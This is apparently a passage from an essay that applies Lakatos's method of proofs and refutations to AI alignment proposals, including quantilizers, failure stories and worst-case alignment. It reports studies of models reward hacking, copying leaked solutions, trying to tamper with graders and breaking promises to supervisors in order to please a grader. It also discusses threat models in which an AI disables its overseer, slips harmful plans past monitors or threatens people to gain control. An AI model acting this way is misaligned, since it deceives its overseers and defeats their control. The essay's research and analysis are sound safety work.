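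Engineers already write documents of roughly the right form, called safety cases. A safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use and divides it into narrower claims until each rests on evidence such as test results. A critic can dispute the evidence, deny one of the claims, or accept them all and argue that together they don't establish the conclusion. Critics could challenge Cauchy's proof in fairly similar ways.

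The AI Security Institute's plan to hand the gaps to specialists works best if the claims are separate. In Cauchy's proof, the teacher could change how he removed triangles without changing the step that flattened the surface. The claims in the ratings proposal are less easily separated, because giving the raters AI assistants strengthens the first claim but makes the argument also depend on the assistants being honest. A commenter on Demski's essay doubted that anyone had yet divided alignment into even two sub-problems that people could work on separately. Demski similarly concluded that researchers often need to know the overall plan before they can usefully solve one part of it.

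A safety case, like any informal proof, also contains only the claims its authors thought of. Listing them is still useful because a critic who finds an omission can at least say where the missing claim belongs.

### A proposal that does have a proof

Demski treats a proposal by Jessica Taylor as a model of good argument. Taylor was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. Her 2016 paper addresses the danger of having a powerful AI maximise a score that leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring action may well find one like this.

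Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it chooses from the top 1%.

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions whose probabilities add up to q, and drops the rest. The probabilities it keeps have to add up to 1 again, so it divides each of them by q. An action it keeps has probability D(a)/q, an action it drops has probability 0, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. So for every action,

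Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the trusted distribution. If a catastrophe costs 1 and everything else costs 0, expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. With q = 0.01 and a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, the probability under the quantilizer is at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

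The bound can't be lower in general. Suppose the trusted distribution makes a million actions equally likely, exactly one of them is catastrophic, and a faulty score ranks that one first. Sampling from the trusted distribution picks the catastrophic action once in a million times, while a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10,000 actions picks it once in 10,000 times, which is exactly as often as the bound allows.

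The limit also explains why the choice is spread over many actions in this particular way. If another agent chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, a critic free to invent the cost function could put all the harm on that action, and the agent would exceed the limit. This critic is a kind of Breaker, and Taylor's theorem bounds the damage the critic can do. MIRI notes that quantilization is optimal among strategies that respect the limit.

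Demski called quantilizers "a venerable illustration of the right way of doing things" because the result gives a meaningful guarantee while assuming very little about what a catastrophe is. The bound holds however bad the score is, and the only assumption about the harm is that it is never negative.

### Breaking the proposal without breaking the theorem

Suppose developers apply a 0.01-quantilizer separately to each of three successive decisions. Each choice can be up to 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a particular sequence of three can be up to 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely. If the trusted distribution produces a catastrophic sequence one time in a million, the bound guarantees only that the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

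The theorem is still true, because it concerns a single choice. The counterexample refutes the further claim that developers can make an AI safe by quantilizing each of its decisions. One remedy is to treat the whole sequence of decisions as a single action and quantilize once, which restores the limit of one in ten thousand. Another is to assume that the harms of separate decisions simply add up. The total harm is then at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, even if the AI takes the decisions one by one.

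Taylor found a counterexample to the second remedy. She imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where the trusted distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. The AI could spell out the code of a dangerous AI this way. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under a coin toss, and all of the harm would come from the combination of trades. A quantilizer that chose each trade separately would not produce this sequence, so the example doesn't show that repeated quantilizing is dangerous in practice. It is a local counterexample, which refutes the assumption that total harm is the sum of the harms of individual actions.

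A different assumption, that the trusted distribution has low expected harm, fails when ordinary actions have large effects that the score doesn't measure. For example, the distribution might contain two equally likely actions, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and one with a hidden harm of 1,000. It seems harmless because these effects average to zero. But if the score slightly favours the harmful action, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it every time and does 1,000 units of harm. The theorem still holds because it counts only harms. The trusted distribution's expected harm is 500, and the bound is twice that, or 1,000.

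Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, made this dependence explicit. If the trusted distribution's average hidden loss, after subtracting hidden benefits, is at most k, and no action has a hidden benefit greater than b, then the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

k/q + (1 − q)b/q.

With b = 0, this is Taylor's bound. In the example with two actions, k = 0, b = 1,000 and q = 0.5, so the bound is 1,000, as it should be. In the earlier example, where q = 0.01 and k = 0.000001, allowing hidden benefits as large as 1 raises the bound from 0.0001 to about 99. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, a quantilizer that departs at all from the trusted distribution has no guarantee. Much as Seidel did for Cauchy's series, Carey took a condition the original proof needed and built it into the statement, so a reader can see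 how much the guarantee depends on it.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks and found that the guarantee poorly predicted where they did well. One task was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey treated this trick as a hidden harm and allowed no hidden benefits, so the theorem applied, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than a program that imitated human players. On a hopping-robot task, where the theorem gave no guarantee, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the designer's true standard than an agent trained to maximise the faulty score.

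Part of the explanation may be that the programs in the experiments were not exactly the quantilizers in the theorem. They learned from samples of human play, since nobody had the full distribution, and they only approximated the top fraction. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of a different approach, risk-averse AIs, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

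A proof makes it easier to locate what is wrong with a proposal, but applying it to a real system requires a further argument that Euler's formula didn't need. A cube is a polyhedron, so the formula applies to it directly. Someone who trains a neural network to act like a quantilizer has to argue separately that the network meets the theorem's conditions, and most of the counterexamples are likely to be found in that argument.

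### Did the polyhedra have a fixed domain?

Lakatos's teacher never defined "polyhedron". He assumed that his pupils could recognise one, and definitions appeared only when counterexamples did. According to the footnotes, even Euclid, who defined the cube, the pyramid and the prism, used the general word without defining it.

The class argues over a spiky solid that Kepler described in 1619 and called the urchin. Its faces are twelve five-pointed stars, each drawn with five lines that cross. It has 12 corners and 30 edges, so V − E + F = 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Whether this refutes Euler's formula depends on whether such a star is a polygon. Delta says it isn't, because its edges cross, and asks what its area could be. Gamma replies that the edges no longer cross if you lift one slightly off the page, and offers to define the area too. Mathematicians disagreed in much the same way. Louis Poinsot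 defended the stars by arguing that the algebra of regular polygons doesn't distinguish them from ordinary ones. Ludwig Schläfli accepted star-shaped solids in general but rejected this one for failing to satisfy the formula.

The teacher leaves the dispute unsettled and asks for a counterexample that even the most restrictive definition would admit, excluding the one that simply stipulates that the formula holds. Alpha produces the picture frame. Such a counterexample lets people agree that a claim has failed without agreeing on where its boundary lies. The Alignment Research Center's rule against borderline thefts of the diamond serves the same purpose.

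According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concepts in Lakatos's account usually start out vague or ambiguous and become precise during a long debate. Demski expects the same of alignment. When researchers play Builder and Breaker, terms such as "agent", "optimisation" and "values" keep coming up, so they can see which concepts need more work. He prefers to state the sub-problems informally for now, so that several exact versions remain possible.

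Taylor's theorem doesn't require anyone to define "catastrophe" in advance, because its bound holds for every non-negative cost function. If a critic thinks of a new kind of harm, the theorem still covers it, and the designers can't exclude it by narrowing the definition. They have to show that the trusted distribution rarely causes it. That could be hard, but it is an empirical question, unlike Delta and Gamma's dispute over the meaning of a word.

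### When a new definition leaves the danger in place

Alignment and the study of polyhedra both lack an agreed definition, but they differ in what happens to a case after someone excludes it.

Even if Delta persuades the class that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron, its corners minus its edges plus its faces still equal 4, and mathematicians can study it under another name. A narrower definition may even be an advance. The solids that behave like a sphere turned out to be a natural class, and separating them from the ring-shaped ones let mathematicians ask what total each kind has.

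Suppose a developer defines an aligned reporter as one whose answers a person would accept after watching the video. The human simulator, which reports what such a person would believe, is then aligned by definition. The claim that training produces an aligned reporter may now be true, but the reporter can still say the diamond is there when it is missing. People therefore can't use the claim to decide whether to rely on the reporter, which is why they wanted it.

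People rely on theorems too. A manufacturer who uses Euler's formula to count the faces of a hollow casting will get the wrong number, whatever anyone calls the casting. So the contrast is not really between mathematics and AI. A restricted claim is safe to use if the user can tell whether a case meets the restriction. The manufacturer can check for a cavity by cutting a casting open.

Some conditions on alignment proposals are much easier to check than others. Developers can make sure that a quantilizer takes only one decision, because they control how many times they run it. They would find it much harder to establish that no ordinary action has a large hidden benefit. Under the improved claim about ratings, the system answers honestly whenever raters could recognise a dishonest answer. This condition is even harder to check, because raters who have been fooled can't know that it has failed.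 Lemma-incorporation has produced a more accurate claim that explains why the scheme fails, but users still can't tell when to trust an answer.

A developer can sometimes turn the restriction into a rule about use. If the claim covers only questions whose answers people can check independently, the developer can refuse to use the system for anything else. This reduces the danger because it limits what the system does as well as what people claim about it. But it also rules out the questions for which a more capable system would be most valuable. Beta lost only generality when he retreated to convex solids, whereas a developer who retreated that far could have a true claim but a proposal that fails Christiano's standard, which requires a safe method to perform about as well as an unsafe one.

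## When does a story of failure count as a refutation?

Anyone can check whether the hollow cube satisfies Euler's formula by counting its corners, edges and faces. A failure story gives people much less to check. It describes a camera, some raters and a plan, but leaves out nearly everything else about their world. If one of the missing details would have stopped the AI, the story doesn't refute the proposal.

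Christiano addresses this difficulty in *My research methodology* by comparing his method with that of computer scientists who design algorithms for the worst case. Their worst case might be a particular graph, a network of points joined by links, on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano concedes that a theorist can specify a graph completely, while nobody can fully describe a story about the world "because there is just too much stuff happening". He accepts that this gives theorists better grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case. But he thinks the difference is usually one of degree, since theorists also begin with a vague description and rarely need to write out the whole graph.

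### How much detail does a counterexample need?

One of his vague descriptions is a graph with two dense clusters and only two links between them. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 points, links join every pair of points within a cluster, and an algorithm explores the graph by following links at random. Each point has links to the 999 others in its cluster, so there are 999,000 possible steps within a cluster and two that lead out. In the long run the algorithm takes all of these steps equally often, so it crosses to the other cluster only about once in 500,000 steps. The description can leave out which points the two connecting links join because the answer is the same in every case.

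The example supports Christiano's reply, but unlike the theorist, a critic who tells a failure story usually can't prove that the missing details make no difference. In the story of the hacked camera, the developers might keep a second recording on a separate machine, or the raters might visit the vault, and the critic has to answer each suggestion separately.

Christiano answers that one can make most stories exact in the respects that matter. He could specify the formal language a model reasons in and the order in which it searches for proofs, then show in a toy setting why it ends up misaligned. Other people could check this example almost as strictly as they could check a graph, but they might doubt that it has much to do with real AI systems. Christiano agrees that neural networks won't learn anything so tidy, but he expects their reasoning to include similar steps. He also doubts that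 a safety method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning, because he hasn't seen a proposal that relies on complexity to work. Someone who made such a proposal could fairly reject the toy counterexample.

### Plausible until someone shows otherwise

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in a comment on the post how Christiano decides that a story is compelling enough for him to go back to looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar.

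Shah was thinking of iterated amplification, a proposal to supervise an AI with the help of AI assistants, which take on pieces of a question that is too hard for one person. Shah recalled that people had objected in about 2016 that the method would work poorly for translating between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Christiano later published what seemed to Shah a clearer and more general version of the same objection and began working on a different algorithm, and Shah wanted to know what had changed.

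Christiano thought he had probably always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail. In 2016 he had hoped that the learning could happen inside the amplified system, but by early 2018 he thought the method needed a new ingredient. He later described the main obstacle as the intermediate results of learning from a large body of data, which are too big for the model to memorise and take too much computation to work out again when it needs them. Even in 2021 he didn't think the approach was obviously unworkable, and he didn't think anyone had written up a clean argument against it.

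The translation example took a long time to have an effect, partly because Christiano, as he said, had not yet worked out what a method had to do to be safe. When he did move on, there was no clear line between heavily changing the old algorithm and replacing it.

A low bar also admits stories with almost no detail. Shah offered one that seems to defeat every proposal, in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in all the circumstances they did consider, and the rule fails when the overlooked one occurs. Christiano said he starts roughly there, then tries to specify the rule, the circumstance, and why the two together would lead the AI to kill people. He can demand more detail on any point, but only a limited number of times, because he could never finish specifying a model with a billion parameters. Both agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah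 said he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgements.

A failure story has survived only the challenges that particular people thought of and had time for, whereas the hollow cube is a counterexample whoever presents it. This is a serious weakness in a standard of refutation. A surviving story may be a good reason for a researcher to work on a different algorithm, since carelessly accepting the old one could do far more harm than wasting a few months, but it doesn't show that the old algorithm fails.

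Another commenter asked what "plausible" meant, noting that a loose enough reading would require a proposal to be safe in every physically possible case. Christiano saw no need for a firm line. He was content for the most plausible remaining story to become less plausible as the work went on, until it was obviously not worth worrying about. Plausibility in this sense comes in degrees, so the same story can count more strongly against a proposal at one time than at another.

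### A counterexample that failed and recovered

Critics can also refute a counterexample, as happened to Christiano's story about imitative generalisation, in which the AI models the world atom by atom.

The story depends on how the search for a good model compares two descriptions of the world. Suppose a description of the atoms takes n bits, and an explanation of how they make up people, cameras and diamonds takes k more. One standard way to favour simplicity is to give a description of L bits a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. Including the explanation then makes the description 2ᵏ times less probable, which is a factor of about 10³⁰ for an explanation of only 100 bits. If both versions predict the data equally well, no amount of data changes this ratio, so the search drops the explanation.

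In the story, the AI also reads its data off a simulated copy of its own computer. That is impossible because a computer uses many atoms to store each bit, so it can't store the state of all its own atoms.

That objection refuted one of the story's lemmas, the claim that the AI models everything from the atoms up. The objection doesn't affect the other important lemma, that an explanation in human terms makes the description longer without improving its predictions. The k extra bits are just as useless in Christiano's revised story, where the AI no longer tracks every atom but still uses concepts that people lack.

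The revision makes the story harder to test. The first version was so specific that Christiano noticed its contradiction after a little inspection. The second doesn't say what the alien concepts are, and it needs a new account of how the AI recovers the data, since the AI no longer simulates the whole computer. Christiano thought the new story probably described something that could happen, but allowed that further work might turn up other contradictions. In Lakatos's classroom, Kappa complained when the teacher protected a lemma by making it vaguer. A critic can protect a counterexample in the same way, so it seems reasonable to ask that the repaired story be about as detailed as the original.

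### Do people agree about counterexamples?

Philosophers have been testing informal claims with counterexamples since Plato. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) provides some evidence of how far they agree on those counterexamples. The study used definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie". One copy of a language model invented a case that the definition got wrong, another copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy then judged 60 of the counterexamples produced by Claude Opus 4.5, at the time Anthropic's most capable model, and Opus judged the same 60.

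On average, the five people accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Each person's verdicts were compared with Opus's, giving 300 pairs. They disagreed in 108 pairs, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. Everyone agreed that a stressed professional poker player who takes no pleasure in the game refutes the definition "a game is an activity done for fun". But when a later counterexample depended on counting children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game, Opus accepted it, while four of the five people said that such make-believe isn't a game.

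The people also disagreed with one another. Pairs of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the cases. Two raters who each accepted 32% at random would agree about 56% of the time (0.32² + 0.68² ≈ 0.56), so the pair that agreed least did little better than chance. The other pairs agreed more often, and Drucker and Mahowald reasonably conclude that the verdicts contain real information about which counterexamples are good.

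These figures don't measure how often researchers would agree about failure stories. The raters differed over make-believe because they understood the word "game" differently, and the Alignment Research Center's rule against borderline thefts of the diamond prevents many such disputes. But failure stories also raise the question of whether the events could happen at all, which hardly comes up with poker players.

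In one part of the study, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy stopped improving after the second round, according to Opus, which rated the results. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, and the true share may have been even lower, since Opus was more lenient than the human raters. The models were told not to merely list exceptions, yet the longer definitions increasingly became lists of special cases. Beta also added exceptions to Euler's formula, but the cavities and tunnels he excluded were real exceptions, while most of the models' later revisions dealt with problems that didn't exist.

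Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the same game, so we can't say people would have done better. But their result is a reason to be cautious about giving Breaker's role to a language model. If Builder has to treat every story as plausible until someone disproves it, a critic that invents mostly bad ones could keep Builder busy indefinitely.

### Letting a machine check the answer

When a claim is about a computer program, nobody has to judge a counterexample by intuition. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives such a claim the same form that Feferman gave Euler's formula. The claim is that every input x that meets the conditions H(x) also has the property P(x), where P(x) means that the program handles x correctly. A counterexample is an input that meets the conditions but that the program handles incorrectly.

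One of their examples is a program that is meant to fill a bag with the most valuable load it can hold, and does so by always choosing the item worth the most per kilogram. Suppose the bag holds 9 kg, one item weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three others each weigh 3 kg and are worth $3. The program takes the 7 kg item, has no room for anything else and ends up with $8, although the three lighter items would have been worth $9. A script confirms that the input obeys the rules of the problem and compares the program's answer with a correct program's answer.

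Sinha and colleagues collected 324 incorrect programs from programming competitions held between January 2024 and January 2025, and asked language models to find an input on which each program failed. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded with 8.6% of them, although the researchers estimated from its competition rating that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers had left out programs that random inputs could break and favoured those that had passed many tests. Still, the results cast doubt on the common assumption that finding a mistake is easier than doing the work correctly.

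Later systems are better at this kind of task. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length are much better at breaking competition programs than models that answer directly. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes counterexamples to mathematical claims and another writes formal proofs that the counterexamples work. It performs much better than earlier systems. The paper also corrects an earlier draft in which the researchers had set the wrong target for a counterexample. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake, because it verifies only the statement that people give it.

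*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) also gives some support to Lakatos's advice to look for the broken lemma. It compared different kinds of feedback for a model repairing a faulty program. On hard problems, a diagnosis of the fault led to better repairs than code for generating a counterexample, by 3.3 to 6.7 points. Adding the counterexample to the diagnosis brought no consistent further benefit. Part of the advantage may be because many reviews contained no counterexample. But the diagnoses were also more specific about what to change, and 82% of the correct ones pointed to particular code.

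### When can an experiment settle a story?

Some failure stories concern training methods that already exist, so researchers can test them by trying the method. One example is the claim that a system trained to earn high ratings will answer honestly. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with the evaluator's top rating to more than 80%. It also made all four kinds of misleading language in the study more common, including weasel words and unverified claims. This refutes the claim that training for high ratings always makes a system more honest. It doesn't refute a version of the claim with better-informed raters, and it is far from showing that an AI would gather resources and hack a camera.

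An observed failure can also reveal which step in the argument was wrong. *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training models on a mixture of tasks, assumed that earning a reward meant a model had done the programming work. The developers then found models copying reference solutions from files that had been left accessible. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the tests from tampering. Like Beta's clauses, each repair closed a known gap without showing that there were no others.

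It is harder to test a story in which the model behaves well only because it expects a reward. As with the two reporters, the good and the bad version give identical answers as long as the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two versions by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

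The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which suggests that the grader's preferences had more influence on the model as training continued. In separate coding tests, the model's sensitivity to the grader's preferences also tended to rise, while its sensitivity to other people's preferences changed comparatively little.

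These results refute the claim that a model trained this way will follow its developers' wishes even when it believes the grader wants something else. They also make it hard to dismiss the first part of Christiano's story as fanciful. But the versions of o3 in the study had received no safety training, so the results don't refute a proposal that includes such training. The experiment also didn't test whether a model would deceive people on a large scale to obtain a reward.

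If the two copies had behaved alike, the reason could have been that the model didn't care about the grader, didn't believe the documents, or recognised the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a newer model, GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. They expect some models to think about graders in tasks that resemble their training but not in ordinary conversation, so a null result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

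*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, comes close to a null result. It reports 38 attempts (1.3%) to raise the score without doing the intended work, across fourteen models and 2,912 trials. Eight of these earned some reward before the developers set it to zero, but no attempt to tamper with the grader succeeded, because the grader used its own protected copy of the code. If the trials were independent and tampering worked in one trial in a thousand, the chance of seeing no success in 2,912 trials would be about 5% (0.999²⁹¹² ≈ 0.05). So the result is fairly good evidence that these models succeed in tampering with this grader in fewer than one trial in a thousand. It doesn't show what they would do with an unprotected grader, or whether a more capable model could get past the protection.

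Researchers can also miss failures that did occur. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that models reached correct answers to science problems by invalid shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking it, in 16% to 42% of cases, depending on the benchmark. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the first study's detector missed 39% of expert-confirmed shortcuts, so its rates are lower bounds. When stuck, weaker models took shortcuts more often than stronger models did, but stronger models' shortcuts were more likely to end in an answer that counted as correct. A falling rate of shortcuts would therefore not be enough to show that the problem was going away.

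Christiano's low bar makes his stories particularly hard to refute with null results, since a failure that could happen may not have happened yet. Experiments can count more strongly against a story that specifies the conditions under which the AI will misbehave. Christiano has suggested testing stories about very capable AI by weakening the overseer, for example by looking for a model that behaves well while the overseer can correct it and disables the overseer as soon as it can. But he pointed out that language models learn from a great deal of human writing and then from human feedback, so they may behave well under any overseer up to about human level. In that case, the failure would appear only in systems that human overseers could no longer follow.

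## Does demanding success in the worst case make a proposal refutable?

Nobody can yet experiment on an AI that human overseers are unable to follow, so people can test claims about such systems only on paper. The claim that a training method will probably work is hard to test this way, because one story in which the method fails doesn't contradict it. Christiano asks for a method that works in the worst case, and a single situation where a method fails refutes the claim that it meets this standard.

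### The claim and the search for counterexamples

Let A be a training algorithm, w a situation in which someone might use it, and W the class of situations that count. A situation includes such facts as how the trained model reasons and what its raters know. Write S(A, w) for "in w, A produces a system that is not egregiously misaligned", and C(A, w) for "in w, that system is competitive", meaning that it performs about as well as the unprotected benchmark for about the same cost. Christiano hopes that

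∃A ∀w ∈ W [S(A, w) ∧ C(A, w)],

or that some algorithm is safe and competitive in every situation in W. Without C, this would be trivially true, because an algorithm that produces a system that does nothing is safe everywhere.

Someone who proposes a particular algorithm, A₁, makes the claim

∀w ∈ W [S(A₁, w) ∧ C(A₁, w)].

The claim that A₁ is safe and competitive in every situation has the same form as Euler's conjecture, so one counterexample refutes it. That counterexample would not refute Christiano's hope, since another algorithm may do better.

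Computer scientists have a procedure for finding an A of this kind, called counterexample-guided search. They use it, for example, to generate programs that must work for every input. It has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate and start an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Look for a case where the candidate fails. If there is none, stop.
3. Add that case to the list.
4. Find a new candidate that works for every case on the list, and return to step 2.

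Suppose we want a positive whole number divisible by every number from 1 to 6. We start with 1, which isn't divisible by 2, so we put 2 on a list of failed cases. Each new candidate is the smallest number divisible by everything on the list. The next candidate, 2, fails for 3, then 6 fails for 4, and 12 fails for 5. The next, 60, works for all the numbers, including 6, which was never on the list. The procedure saves effort because each new candidate has to handle only a short list of cases.

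In Christiano's version, the candidates are algorithms and the cases are failure stories. He argues in *My research methodology* that this lets him work faster, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice. This advantage lasts only while failure stories are easy to find. The search for a number ends with a proof because we can check all six cases, but Christiano can't check every situation in W. If he finds no failure story, he still doesn't know that the algorithm works.

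### Choosing the situations that count

Now suppose the number must be divisible by every positive whole number. No candidate x can succeed, because x + 1 never divides x. Each refutation is correct, but refutations no longer help us choose between 12 and 60, since both fail.

The same happens if W includes every conceivable situation. Suppose a trained system has to answer yes or no to a question unlike any in its training. W contains one situation where the correct answer is yes and another where it is no, with identical training data in both. The system answers wrongly in at least one of them whichever learning algorithm trained it, so the objection counts equally against every algorithm. This is the basic idea of the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning.

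One way to make worst-case success achievable is to demand less of the system. A system that has no evidence about a question and guesses wrong is not egregiously misaligned, because it hasn't deceived anyone. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, similarly required honest answers only to questions where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Learning theorists also lower their demands. No learner can guarantee accurate predictions on all possible data, but some can guarantee that in the long run they will do nearly as well as the best of a fixed set of advisers.

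Christiano thinks that avoiding egregious misalignment is a modest enough goal to be achievable in the worst case. He compares such misalignment to a malicious file that, when someone unzips it, makes their computer send every keystroke to a stranger. He thinks careful programmers should be able to rule that out, whatever they later learn about compression. He has no such intuition about bridges, and his first reaction would be to ask why a bridge that stands up even in the worst case should be possible. Commenters objected that misalignment is the default and that nobody can yet sketch a design that avoids it. Christiano agreed that insecure software is also, in a sense, the default. His analogy gives a reason to look for a solution, but it isn't evidence that anyone is close to one.

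Even with a modest demand, W needs some boundary. Christiano and colleagues defend their Bayes-net test case by arguing that it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. If W excluded only inconsistent and impossible situations, it would still include one where a rival's AI has taken over the world before the developers finish training theirs. Excluding that situation requires an assumption about the world.

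Christiano's example of such an assumption is strategy-stealing. The name comes from a proof about certain games, which shows that the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could use it too. In AI, the assumption is that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, and can later use that influence for any purpose they choose. If people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the people can split into 99 groups that each follow the AI's strategy with 1% of resources. They should then expect to end up with about 99% of the influence, but by the same reasoning they would end up with only 1% if they began with 1%.

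The assumption fails if the unaligned AI threatens to release a deadly disease. People can't make the same threat, because the AI can't fall ill. Suppose a proposer has argued that people will stay in control if they use the systems an algorithm produces, because those systems do what their operators want and are as capable as unaligned ones. Both premises could be true and people could still lose control because of the disease, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

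If the proposer adds "unless an AI threatens people with a disease", that is exception-barring, and the next critic can describe a threat to the food supply. Making the strategy-stealing assumption a condition is lemma-incorporation, because the assumption supplies the missing step. The condition covers both threats, as well as the case where people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time.

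The same assumption would not answer the hacked-camera story. That story is an objection to the premise that the system does what its operators want, and the ability to copy a rival's strategy doesn't help raters notice tampering. If a proposer restricted W to situations where "aligned AI prevails" in order to exclude the camera, they would only be barring an exception.

If Christiano adds an assumption like this because he has run out of algorithms, his motive is much like Beta's, but the assumption can still be a genuine lemma if the argument needs it. It may be false, but stating it gives other people a separate problem to work on, such as defending against engineered diseases.

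Measurement can show whether some restrictions on W hold. Christiano expects most alignment schemes to depend on quantities that only experiments can determine. For example, a proof might establish that safe training takes at most a fixed multiple of the resources used in ordinary training, without determining whether that multiple is 1.01 or 101. The claim would then cover only situations where the multiple is small enough, and developers could measure whether theirs was one of them.

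### What would it take to show that no algorithm works?

Christiano would also count it as success to explain why alignment is impossible. The claim to establish would then be the negation of his hope:

∀A ∃w ∈ W [¬S(A, w) ∨ ¬C(A, w)].

Every algorithm fails in some situation, though the situation may differ between algorithms. ARC could describe such a situation for every training strategy its researchers had thought of, but an impossibility proof also has to cover the strategies that nobody has thought of.

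Computer scientists do this by starting with an arbitrary algorithm and constructing a situation that defeats it. In a standard example, two generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general decides whether to attack that day. The generals want a procedure that makes both of them attack if he decides to and every messenger gets through. Under the same procedure, neither may attack if he decides against it, and neither may ever attack alone.

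Suppose a procedure achieves this, and the first general decides to attack but the enemy captures the last messenger. The general who sent that messenger can't tell, so he still attacks, and the other general must attack too. The same reasoning applies if the enemy captures the last two messengers, then the last three, and so on until none gets through. The second general must therefore attack when he has heard nothing. But he might also hear nothing when the first general has decided not to attack, and he would then attack alone. So no procedure can work for every decision and every pattern of captures.

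The proof also shows how to make the problem solvable. If the enemy can capture at most three messengers, the first general can send four with the same order. Christiano hopes that a general account of why alignment fails might similarly identify extra assumptions about the world that any successful approach would need.

A stronger result would be a single situation that defeats every algorithm (∃w ∀A). Christiano hopes that even failed research will identify "hard cases", simple situations where egregious misalignment seems inevitable. Every algorithm could fail in some situation without any one situation defeating them all. Similarly, no positive integer x is divisible by every positive integer, because x + 1 doesn't divide it, but no single integer rules out every candidate, because each integer divides itself. If alignment were like this, developers who could find out which situation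 they were in might still choose an algorithm that worked there, whereas in a hard case that knowledge wouldn't help them.

In 2021, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that appears to work in the worst case. He was optimistic partly because theorists surprisingly often either solve a problem or understand why they can't. He acknowledged exceptions such as P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But even there, theorists have learned something about why a proof is hard to find.

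He thought alignment's very imprecise problem statement was one big reason to be more sceptical about it than about other theoretical problems. This imprecision affects an impossibility proof more than an ordinary counterexample. To refute one algorithm, Breaker and Builder need to agree only that one situation belongs in W. To show that no algorithm works, they would also need to define "training algorithm" broadly enough to include ideas nobody has had yet.

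### Does a worst-case failure matter in practice?

A proposal can fail in the worst case and still work in every system anyone builds. How much we can learn about real systems from such a failure depends on why the researchers assumed the worst case. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished several reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which he wrote after noticing that he had confused two of them.

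Sometimes an opponent is searching for the failure, and then a counterexample is strong evidence about what a capable system will do. Suppose ten people check the plans of an AI that is trying to get a harmful one past them. Even if very few plans would fool them, that offers little protection, because the AI is looking for those plans. Anyone who calls such a plan far-fetched has to argue that the AI isn't searching for it, that it doesn't exist, or that it is too hard to find.

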